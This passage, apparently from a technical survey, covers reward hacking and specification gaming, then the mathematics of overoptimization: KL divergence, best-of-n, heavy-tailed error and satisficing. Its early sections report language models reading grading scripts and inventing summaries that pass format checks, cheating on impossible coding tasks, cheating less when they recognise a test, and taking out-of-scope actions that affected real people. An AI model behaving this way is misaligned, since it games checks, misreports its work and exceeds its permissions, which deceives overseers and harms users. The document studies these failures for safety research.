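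Checking whether the proxy correlated with the true reward would not have warned the designers, because the correlation was strongly positive in most cases, even in trained agents that gamed the proxy. Pan and colleagues also tried to flag bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy from a small or medium-sized network, but every detector they tested did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

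### When the policy can reason

The small networks in these simulations had to find their exploits by chance. A language model already knows how tests, graders and files usually work, so it can sometimes infer an exploit on its first attempt. Suppose a model opens the grading code in 20% of its attempts and exploits a flaw in 10% of those. The exploit then has a 2% chance of occurring in each attempt and a 73% chance of appearing in 64 rollouts, instead of 6%, which nearly eliminates the slow search for an exploit.

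Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 several tasks, one of which was to summarize an article from a file that turned out to be empty. The model read the grading script, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary in the right format. It did this without any training on that task. When the researchers told models to skip tasks they couldn't do, the rate of this behaviour fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model tested, which suggests that the models had made things up mostly because it was the easiest way to finish.

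After RL training for reasoning, the rate of gaming rose by an average of 301% in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' coding tasks and 43% in their other tasks. Much of the RL training used coding problems, so the models may have practised similar exploits then, but the researchers could not separate this from the effect of reasoning itself.

Letting a trained model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Every model had at least one task where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with reasoning switched off as at any other setting.

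### Locking into the easy exploit

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studies language models during RL in small grid puzzles that researchers designed in 2017 to test safety. The agent receives an observed reward, the proxy, while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao converted the grids to text and told the models which actions they could take, but not what the goal was.

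One puzzle, Boat Race, rewards the agent for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction around a track. The designer wants laps, but an agent can also earn reward by repeatedly stepping onto one arrow and back off. GPT-5-mini did this without any training on the puzzle. Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These models scored near the bottom on both measures before training, and all of them learned the back-and-forth trick during it.

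At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the trained models earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score of about 0. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the puzzle, with an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. Completing laps therefore scored at least as well as the exploit, even on the flawed reward. The trained models missed it because they found the exploit immediately and, as far as Çağatan and Zhao could tell, never sampled a lap. Each training group had only four rollouts, so even a behaviour with a 1% chance per rollout would appear in only about 4% of groups.

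In this case a weak search caused the gaming, and the obvious ways to widen it didn't help. Rewarding individual steps instead of whole attempts made no difference, because there were still no good attempts to learn from. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit in another puzzle but didn't prevent it. The researchers also tried a standard bonus for randomness, but random variation in single words is a poor way to produce a sustained change of plan. A small bonus had no effect, and one ten times larger made the models' output incoherent.

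In the other puzzle, Absent Supervisor, the agent loses observed reward for taking a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the better two of three runs ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. For a model with 14 billion, the figures were about 40 and 25. The larger model did better on the hidden score, which measures what the designer wanted, but the gap between observed reward and hidden score stayed at about 15 points.

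A failure to explore can look like specification gaming even when the reward is accurate. In a third puzzle, an agent must cross an island without falling into the water, and it loses a point for every step. The smaller models learned to walk straight into the water, because ending quickly lost them fewer points than wandering around. In one run, the largest model found the real goal and scored close to the maximum.

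Good behaviour can be accidental too. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well in a puzzle that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an item to collect.

### Which failures RL creates

A model that games its reward after RL may have behaved the same way beforehand. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate behavior that RL introduced from behavior the model already had. They trained image-and-text models to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. A much larger model judged the results, and the researchers compared each answer with one from the same model before RL.

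Yao and colleagues' reward hacking rate is the share of all answers that the judge classed as hacking. Their newly rewarded failure rate is the share among only the answers that earned more proxy reward than the earlier model's answer. If RL raises the proxy reward on 40 of 100 questions, and 20 of those 40 answers are hacks along with 10 of the other 60, the reward hacking rate is 30% and the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%. The gains in proxy reward then came disproportionately from hacking. Yao and colleagues found that the newly rewarded failure rate was higher in several settings and concluded that RL was actively creating failures.

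That conclusion is a little too strong for this measure, which doesn't account for whether the earlier answer was already a hack. A direct comparison of the answers supports it better. Under the crudest reward, the judge rated 54.9% of the largest model's answers as worse than that model's answers before RL.

The crudest reward scored only the form of an answer and strongly favoured refusals. A second version also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check for details from the image. The table gives the reward hacking rate for each version on clear-cut questions, by number of parameters.

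| Reward | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With reference answer and image keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models gamed less here, the opposite of the pattern in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation. One likely reason is that refusing everything takes no skill, while extra capacity may help a model find something better. The image check made matters worse at every size because a model could pass it by mentioning objects without looking properly. When Yao and colleagues had a capable model check the visual evidence in a separate task about charts, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

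They also compared RL algorithms under an absurd reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. GRPO produced hacking rates of 48% to 53%, depending on model size, and RLOO produced rates of 67% to 68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion, slightly below GRPO's.

Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's result to the way it rescales rewards. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts but keeps the size of the difference. If one rollout in a group of eight contains the phrase, RLOO gives it a weight of 6 and GRPO gives it 2.6. But in the 2-billion-parameter runs, RLOO also reached high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. The GRPO runs may have gamed the reward less only because they had optimized it less by the end, so we can't conclude from this comparison that GRPO would game the reward less at the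 same proxy reward.

### Frontier models in late 2026

Developers' recent figures mostly show less gaming from more capable models. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, gives results on coding problems with no legitimate solution. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20% when the prompt told it not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45%, or 37.5% when told not to.

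OpenAI tested whether models given hard or impossible tasks would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra was also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there, which makes the fall in flags harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that an absence of failures in these tests doesn't establish reliability elsewhere.

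A tentative outside test in November found a similar improvement in Anthropic's models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts across a set of tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. On one of the tasks where Fable 5.2 cheated, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaws.

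Part of the improvement may be that newer models recognize tests. As cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's analysis found that awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic said little about the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

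Behaviour in tests can also have real consequences. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organizations.

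These tests use different tasks and definitions, so their rates aren't comparable. They also provide little evidence about search methods, because the developers changed the data, the rewards and the models together. But they are evidence against any rule that a more capable model must game more.

### Changing the prompt instead of the reward

Developers can also reduce gaming during RL without repairing the reward or weakening the optimizer. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents one such method. The model first answers a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, such as one telling it not to write code just for the tests. The update then treats each answer as a response to a different prompt that permits the misbehaviour.

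The first prompt makes exploits rarer in the samples. If it cut an exploit's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding it in a round of 64 rollouts would fall from 6% to 0.6%. The swapped prompt deals with exploits that still appear. When the flawed reward reinforces one, the model learns to use it when the prompt allows it, rather than unprompted. Because most samples are honest, the model also learns to resist misbehaving when it has permission.

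Azarbal and colleagues report that this stopped models from learning to write special cases for incorrect tests or to overwrite the function that evaluated their code. It also worked against flattery and chat answers that met the evaluation criteria but were worse to read.

The method depends partly on how well the first prompt suppresses exploits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that a prompt that named and forbade the exploit cut gaming to almost nothing in a task about logging sales, but had a much smaller effect on coding tasks with an incorrect test. They expect such prompts to work less well in practice, because a designer rarely knows every exploit in advance.

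## Measuring optimization strength: when more pressure makes gaming worse

To study whether stronger optimization causes more gaming, researchers usually measure strength by how far a method has moved from the base distribution, using KL divergence. They can't use training steps for best-of-n because it has none, and two RL algorithms can optimize by very different amounts in the same number of steps. This second problem affected Yao and colleagues' comparison of GRPO with RLOO.

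### KL divergence and the best-of-n bound

If the base distribution gives an output $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y)$, and the optimized policy gives it $\pi(y)$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Suppose the base model produces some output once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats from the base model. A policy that produces it once in 100 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the base model, has a divergence of 0.014 nats. Making a rare output ten times as common therefore adds little KL divergence, as long as the output stays rare.

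For best-of-n, we can work out the KL divergence without running anything. Rank all possible outputs by proxy score, and let $u$ be the share of the base distribution that scores below a given output. For a random output, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of $n$ outputs, $u$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, which gives

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

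The formula gives 0.19 nats for the best of 2, 1.2 for the best of 8, 3.2 for the best of 64 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proved that these values are upper bounds, although researchers had long treated the formula as exact, according to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). The formula overstates the divergence when single outputs have substantial probability. If the highest-scoring output makes up 10% of the base distribution, the KL divergence cannot exceed $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats, no matter how many samples we draw.

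### The 2022 scaling laws

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the true reward. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of those comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or the RL algorithm PPO, and tracked the gold score.

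The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gains, $\beta$ sets the later losses, and both differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

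The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 samples. The whole gain is lost at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples, and few people would draw that many. RL can overshoot its peak with much less compute. Its curve falls more slowly, returning to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. But Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence in RL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

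Larger proxy reward models were less prone to overoptimization, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as their size increased. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about as large. This differs from Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks often gamed more, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

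At a given KL divergence, RL had both gained less and lost less than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues concluded from this that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, not that RL is gentler. A policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward, such as preferring one synonym to another, and those changes add to the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. A tiny, well-aimed change can shift the scores a lot while adding little KL divergence. The methods looked much more alike when compared at the same proxy score, though RL started with a lower gold score than best-of-n and reached a higher peak.

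They also tested a common safeguard, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reward. In their setup it worked no better than stopping early. When policies had moved the same distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but the proxy score was higher with it, so the proxy overstated the penalized policies' quality by more. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

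### What later work added

For any given KL divergence, the highest proxy reward comes from multiplying each output's base probability by $e^{\lambda \hat r(y)}$, where $\hat r(y)$ is its proxy score and $\lambda$ sets the strength, and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. This method, called exponential tilting, is what RL with a KL penalty would produce if training worked perfectly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that best-of-n becomes equivalent to it in the limit. In practice, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reports that best-of-n often beats RL with a KL penalty when the methods are compared by how often a judge prefers their answers at a given KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise describes PPO as using much more KL than best-of-n. The extra KL therefore probably comes from drift during training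 rather than from RL's objective.

Some methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimize too, and that the RL curve fitted their results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

The 2022 study left open how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took this up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and gave best-of-n up to 8,192 answers per prompt. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

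$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When $K$ is the smaller term, more optimization can help. Once the data term is smaller, further optimization can't raise the limit.

This limit rises very slowly with more data. Doubling the limit requires quadrupling the logarithm, so if $2pM$ is about 1,000, $2pM$ would have to grow to about a trillion. By the same formula, ten times as much data supports about 2.3 more nats, or roughly ten times as many samples in best-of-n.

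In the experiments, the highest gold score each proxy could produce grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, though plain $\log M$ did almost as well at 99.0%. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better than the alternatives. Best-of-n and exponential tilting followed the same law. But Aouad and colleagues simulated the tilting by reweighting sampled answers, so their result doesn't include the drift of real RL training.

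### Five outputs and two flawed proxies

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not whether it has moved towards the proxy's errors. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows how much this matters with an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model has five possible outputs:

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
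| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without optimization, the average true reward is 0.3085. Proxy A badly overrates d and e, which together make up only 4% of the base distribution. Proxy B badly overrates only a, which makes up half of the distribution.

If outputs are ranked by proxy score and $F_i$ is the total base probability of output $i$ and everything ranked below it, then all $n$ samples fall at or below $i$ with probability $F_i^n$. Best-of-n therefore returns $i$ with probability $F_i^n - F_{i-1}^n$. Under proxy A, for example, the best of 8 is c with probability $0.96^8 - 0.80^8 \approx 0.55$.

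| Samples | Proxy A score | True reward under A | Proxy B score | True reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.3085 | 0.751 | 0.3085 |
| 2 | 0.474 | 0.477 | 0.847 | 0.179 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 | 0.900 | 0.003 |
| 64 | 0.933 | 0.354 | 0.900 | 0.000 |
| No limit | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0 |

Under proxy A, a little selection replaces the worthless output a with the good output c. The true reward peaks at 8 samples, because with more samples d and then e start to appear and are selected instead. Under proxy B, the exploit is already the model's most common output, so the true reward falls from the start, and even the best of 2 samples has a lower true reward than a random output.

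No single limit on KL divergence suits both proxies. The best result under proxy A has a KL divergence of 1.11 nats. Under proxy B, the divergence can't exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, because $a$ starts with a probability of one half, and at that maximum no true reward is left. A limit loose enough to allow the best result under proxy A would therefore not prevent total failure under proxy B.

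Wahi also used exponential tilting to stand in for flexible training. Under proxy A, its true reward peaked at about 0.666, then fell to 0.398 at the strongest setting. Under proxy B, its true reward fell from the start, as it did with best-of-n. A more restricted method, standing in for rewriting a prompt, could shift probability only along one fixed direction and by a limited amount. This limit kept it from concentrating on e, so it finished with a true reward of 0.603 under proxy A. Under proxy B, it finished at 0.042.

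KL divergence does provide one general guarantee. If the proxy's error on any output lies within a range of width $M$, optimization can change the average error by at most $M\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. This bound is rarely reassuring. With $M = 1$, it allows choosing the best of just 2 samples to add up to 0.31 to the average error.

A method that shifts a model's probabilities further can even have a smaller maximum error. In Wahi's counterexample, a model has three equally likely outputs, all with a true reward of 0, but the proxy wrongly gives the second one a score of 1. One method can either leave the model alone or shift its probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Another can leave it alone or shift them to about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The first method's shift is 0.280 nats, but it takes probability away from the wrongly scored output, so its maximum average error is the one-third that the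 model started with. The other method's shift is only 0.013 nats and can produce an average error of 0.4.

### How the curve can bend

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible shapes for the true reward as best-of-n draws more samples:

- It keeps improving.
- It improves and then declines, which is the usual picture of reward hacking.
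- It declines and then improves, which they call "reward grokking".
- It declines from the start.

The shape depends on the true reward at each point in the proxy's ranking. If $Q(u)$ is the average true reward of outputs that score above a share $u$ of the base distribution, the average true reward of best-of-n is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

Drawing more samples makes the selected answer more likely to come from the top of the reward model's ranking. At $n = 64$, it comes from the top 1% nearly half the time. A reward model can therefore rank answers very well on average and still lead to bad selections if its mistakes are concentrated among the highest scores.

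Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose that the bottom half of the ranking has a true reward of 0.6, the next 40% has 1, the next 9% has 0, and the top 1% has 1. The average true reward rises from 0.71 with one sample to 0.73 with two, falls to 0.44 with ten and 0.29 with 24, then recovers to 0.63 with 100 and almost 1 with 1,000, so stopping at the first decline would miss the best results.

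Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a weaker rule in *Whether or Where?*, that the best-of-n curve can't change direction more often than $Q$ does. So if $Q$ changes direction at most once, the four shapes are the only possibilities. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, it is also safe to stop raising $n$ when the curve first declines. Both proxies in the five-output example meet this stricter condition. Under proxy B, $Q$ rises through the lower half of the ranking and then drops to zero, but the curve is already past its peak at $n = 1$.

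Gui and colleagues also looked for declines in real collections of answers, covering several kinds of task and many reward models. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. This is reassuring about small numbers of samples, but the collections had only 32 answers per prompt. A flaw in the top 1% of the ranking barely affects the curve until $n$ approaches 100, so a curve that rises up to 32 samples is weak evidence of what happens at 1,000.

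The peak can also move for mundane reasons. In a separate test with 256 answers to each maths problem, one reward model's best results came at 64 samples when it was given the question and the answer together. When it was given only the answer, its results peaked at 4 samples, and by 256 the share of correct answers had fallen by 6 percentage points. The decline disappeared when the researchers kept the usual layout but masked the question, so it was probably caused by the change in format rather than the missing information.

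Drawing fewer samples is one way to stay near the peak, and soft best-of-n is another. It draws $n$ samples and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat r}$, so a sample with a high score is more likely to be picked but not certain to be. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, with a proxy that was accurate except among the top 5% of scores, where higher scores meant lower true reward. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

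They also trained small proxy reward models on a larger model's preferences. When ordinary best-of-n overoptimized, soft best-of-n could reach the peak true reward and stay there. When the proxy consistently disagreed with the true reward, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the proxy. Choosing $\lambda$ this way requires some measurements of the true reward, because without them a designer can't tell whether the proxy is more like A or B.

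### Heavy-tailed error

Suppose that a proxy score is the true reward plus random error, and that the reward and the error are independent and normally distributed. Selecting high scores then favors outputs whose errors raise the score, as well as good outputs. As selection gets stronger, the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues pointed out that the declines in true reward they observed must therefore have another cause, and suspected that the proxies failed on outputs unlike their training data.

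Another possibility is that extreme errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ as $x$ grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Because they have hardly moved, their true reward can be no better than the base model's. (The name comes from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

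A policy can raise its average error by very occasionally producing outputs with enormous errors. For example, it can raise the average by about 10 with errors above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs, or errors above a million in 0.001% of them. The table gives the KL divergence of each option for three kinds of error. The last column gives the average true reward of outputs with extremely high scores in a different case, where the true reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

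| Error | KL using errors above 1,000 | KL using errors above 1,000,000 | True reward at extreme scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 5,000 | 5,000,000 | 1 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.73 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^3$ | 0.15 | 0.0003 | 0.5 |

If errors are normally distributed, exploiting rarer and larger errors incurs a much larger KL penalty. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, the penalty stays level. With power-law errors, it falls towards zero, so it barely discourages the policy from exploiting them.

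The last column follows from a theorem by Gui and colleagues. If errors are normal, an extremely high score is strong evidence of a good output, because even a slightly larger error would be far less likely. If errors follow a power law, an error of 1,001 is almost as likely as an error of 1,000, so the score is almost no evidence of the output's quality. As best-of-n draws more samples, the true reward of the output it selects keeps improving with normal errors and levels off with Laplace errors. With heavy-tailed errors, the true reward eventually falls back to its starting level.

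Best-of-n is still safer than a KL penalty here, because it can't make any output more than $n$ times as likely as before. In the table, the power-law policy with errors above 1,000 makes those errors 10 million times as likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a related measure that increases more when rare outputs become many times more likely. Under one common version, the two power-law policies have Rényi divergences of 11.5 and 18.4, compared with KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003, so the more extreme policy no longer has the smaller penalty. They prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the reward under control for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards where a KL limit can fail.

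It isn't clear that real reward models have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings that one of the models would give extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of outputs would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find a string with a more extreme score, and they warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common elsewhere, such as in financial returns.

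If the tails are light, Kwa and colleagues think the gold scores declined in 2022 probably because the error depended on the true reward. That dependence alone can cause a decline, even when the errors are normally distributed. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true reward of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The other half are bad, with a true reward of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 2 is good with probability 67%. This falls to 45% at a score of 3 and below 0.1% at a score of 6, because almost all the extreme scores come from bad answers with large errors. Gui and colleagues prove that this kind of error can make best-of-n perform worse than random selection.

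*Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that how strongly to select for high proxy scores should depend on the upper tail of the score distribution, and proposes adjusting the selection strength for each prompt.

### Penalizing uncertain scores

Softer selection gives slightly less weight to every high score, while a more targeted approach gives less weight only to scores the reward model is likely to get wrong.

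Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it trained on, so its prediction error serves as a measure of uncertainty. The adjusted score is

$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(y) = \hat r(y) - \lambda \, \lVert P(y) - T(y) \rVert^2$$

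where $T(y)$ is the reward model's representation and $P(y)$ is the prediction. Best-of-n then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score. This "pessimistic" selection reverses an older technique in RL, which rewards an agent for finding things that it can't yet predict.

Yu and colleagues tested it with a 3-billion-parameter language model on three sets of problems: school maths (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). They trained the predictor only on answers to school maths problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the best number of samples and with 512 samples.

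| Selection by | GSM8K, best / at 512 | MATH-500, best / at 512 | BigBench-Hard, best / at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On school maths, the penalty nearly eliminated the decline. It also raised performance above the peak reached with the reward model alone, which drawing fewer samples could not have done.

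On the other two sets, the best method ignored the reward model and picked whichever answer looked most typical. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which was unreliable on harder problems and gave higher scores to answers that only looked thorough. But the penalty may owe part of its success to formatting. In one of their examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and wordy, and it lacked the required marker before the final number. The penalty moved that answer down to 996th place and raised a correct, properly formatted one from 976th to first.

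The penalty also depends on the predictor being less accurate on unusual answers than on typical ones. More elaborate predictors matched the reward model's representations more closely but produced slightly worse selections, because they also predicted unusual answers well. Predicting the output of a random network, as the older RL technique does, worked much less well. Even with the best setting, this approach reached 74.9% accuracy at 512 samples, compared with 81.0% for the new method in the same test.

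An earlier paper, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), showed that the loss from best-of-n can grow with the square root of the number of samples when the reward model makes errors. It proposed keeping the whole distribution of selected answers close to the base model's. Yu and colleagues object that this proposal is too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Their own penalty is more selective, but it still counts against an excellent answer that looks strange.

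In the five-output example, a penalty on unusual outputs would work well under proxy A. Subtracting a little more than 0.12 from d's score and 0.20 from e's would leave c with the highest score. The true reward of best-of-n would then approach 0.9 as the number of samples grew, compared with a peak of 0.68 without the penalty. The penalty would not help under proxy B, because the overrated output is also the most typical one.

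## Satisficing: stopping at good enough

An optimizer that penalizes uncertain scores still searches for the highest adjusted score. A satisficer instead accepts any option that is good enough. Satisficing comes from economics, where it was unrelated to flawed objectives.

### Simon's reason for stopping

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) challenged the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows what every option leads to and can calculate which is best. Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations in complex situations. He proposed dividing outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones instead. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide to take any offer of at least $15,000. If offers arrive one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next, this rule makes the decision easy. Simon also tried the method on two chess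 positions. Looking eight moves ahead for each player gives about $10^{24}$ legal lines of play, but by searching only for clearly won positions he had to examine fewer than 100.

*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews more than 60 years of research on satisficing. It found that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the agent knows all the options and their probabilities. Satisficing can do better when the agent doesn't know them, or when the problem is too large to solve.

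These arguments concern limited knowledge and computation, and they depend on the assumption that a result that meets the threshold is actually good enough. An offer of $15,000 is worth $15,000 to the seller, but a proxy score of 0.8 could come from either a legitimate solution or an exploit. Using a threshold for safety therefore needs a separate argument.

### The case for a threshold

A satisficer accepts any action $a$ whose proxy score $\hat r(a)$ is at least a threshold $t$, so its acceptable actions are

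$$A_t = \{a : \hat r(a) \ge t\}$$

The argument that this is safer than maximizing rests on three premises:

- Extreme scores require extreme actions.
- Ordinary actions can reach a modest threshold.
- An agent with a modest threshold will choose an ordinary action.

Extreme scores often require extreme actions, as with the 23-metre lens, but not always. In the five-output example from the previous section, proxy B gives its highest score to a, the model's most common output.

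To set a threshold that ordinary actions can reach, the designer needs some knowledge of what honest solutions score. If the threshold is too high, the system searches endlessly, which satisficing was supposed to prevent. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows this for a simple learning rule, whose exploration never settles when the satisfaction level is too high.

The last premise doesn't follow from the definition at all. The highest-scoring action always belongs to $A_t$, if anything does, so even a maximizer counts as a satisficer. With proxy A and $t = 0.8$, the acceptable outputs are c, d and e, which have true rewards of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The result depends entirely on how the agent chooses among them:

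| Rule for choosing | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable score | 0.90 |
| First acceptable output drawn from the base distribution | 0.79 |
| Equal chances for c, d and e | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 0.10 |

Best-of-n reached at most 0.68 on this proxy, so two of the rules do better and two do worse. Drawing outputs until one is acceptable takes five draws on average and amounts to choosing at random from the top 20% of the base distribution, as a quantilizer does.

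Even a good rule is sensitive to the threshold. At $t = 0.81$, c is no longer acceptable, so the average true reward from drawing options until one passes falls from 0.79 to 0.36.

Under proxy B, a and c pass the threshold $t = 0.8$. Sampling until an output passes gives an average true reward of 0.22, which is worse than the 0.31 the model gets with no optimization. No threshold can exclude a without excluding everything, because a has the highest score. Choosing the output with the lowest passing score would still select c, but only because no worse output scores between 0.8 and 0.85.

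### Undefined behaviour

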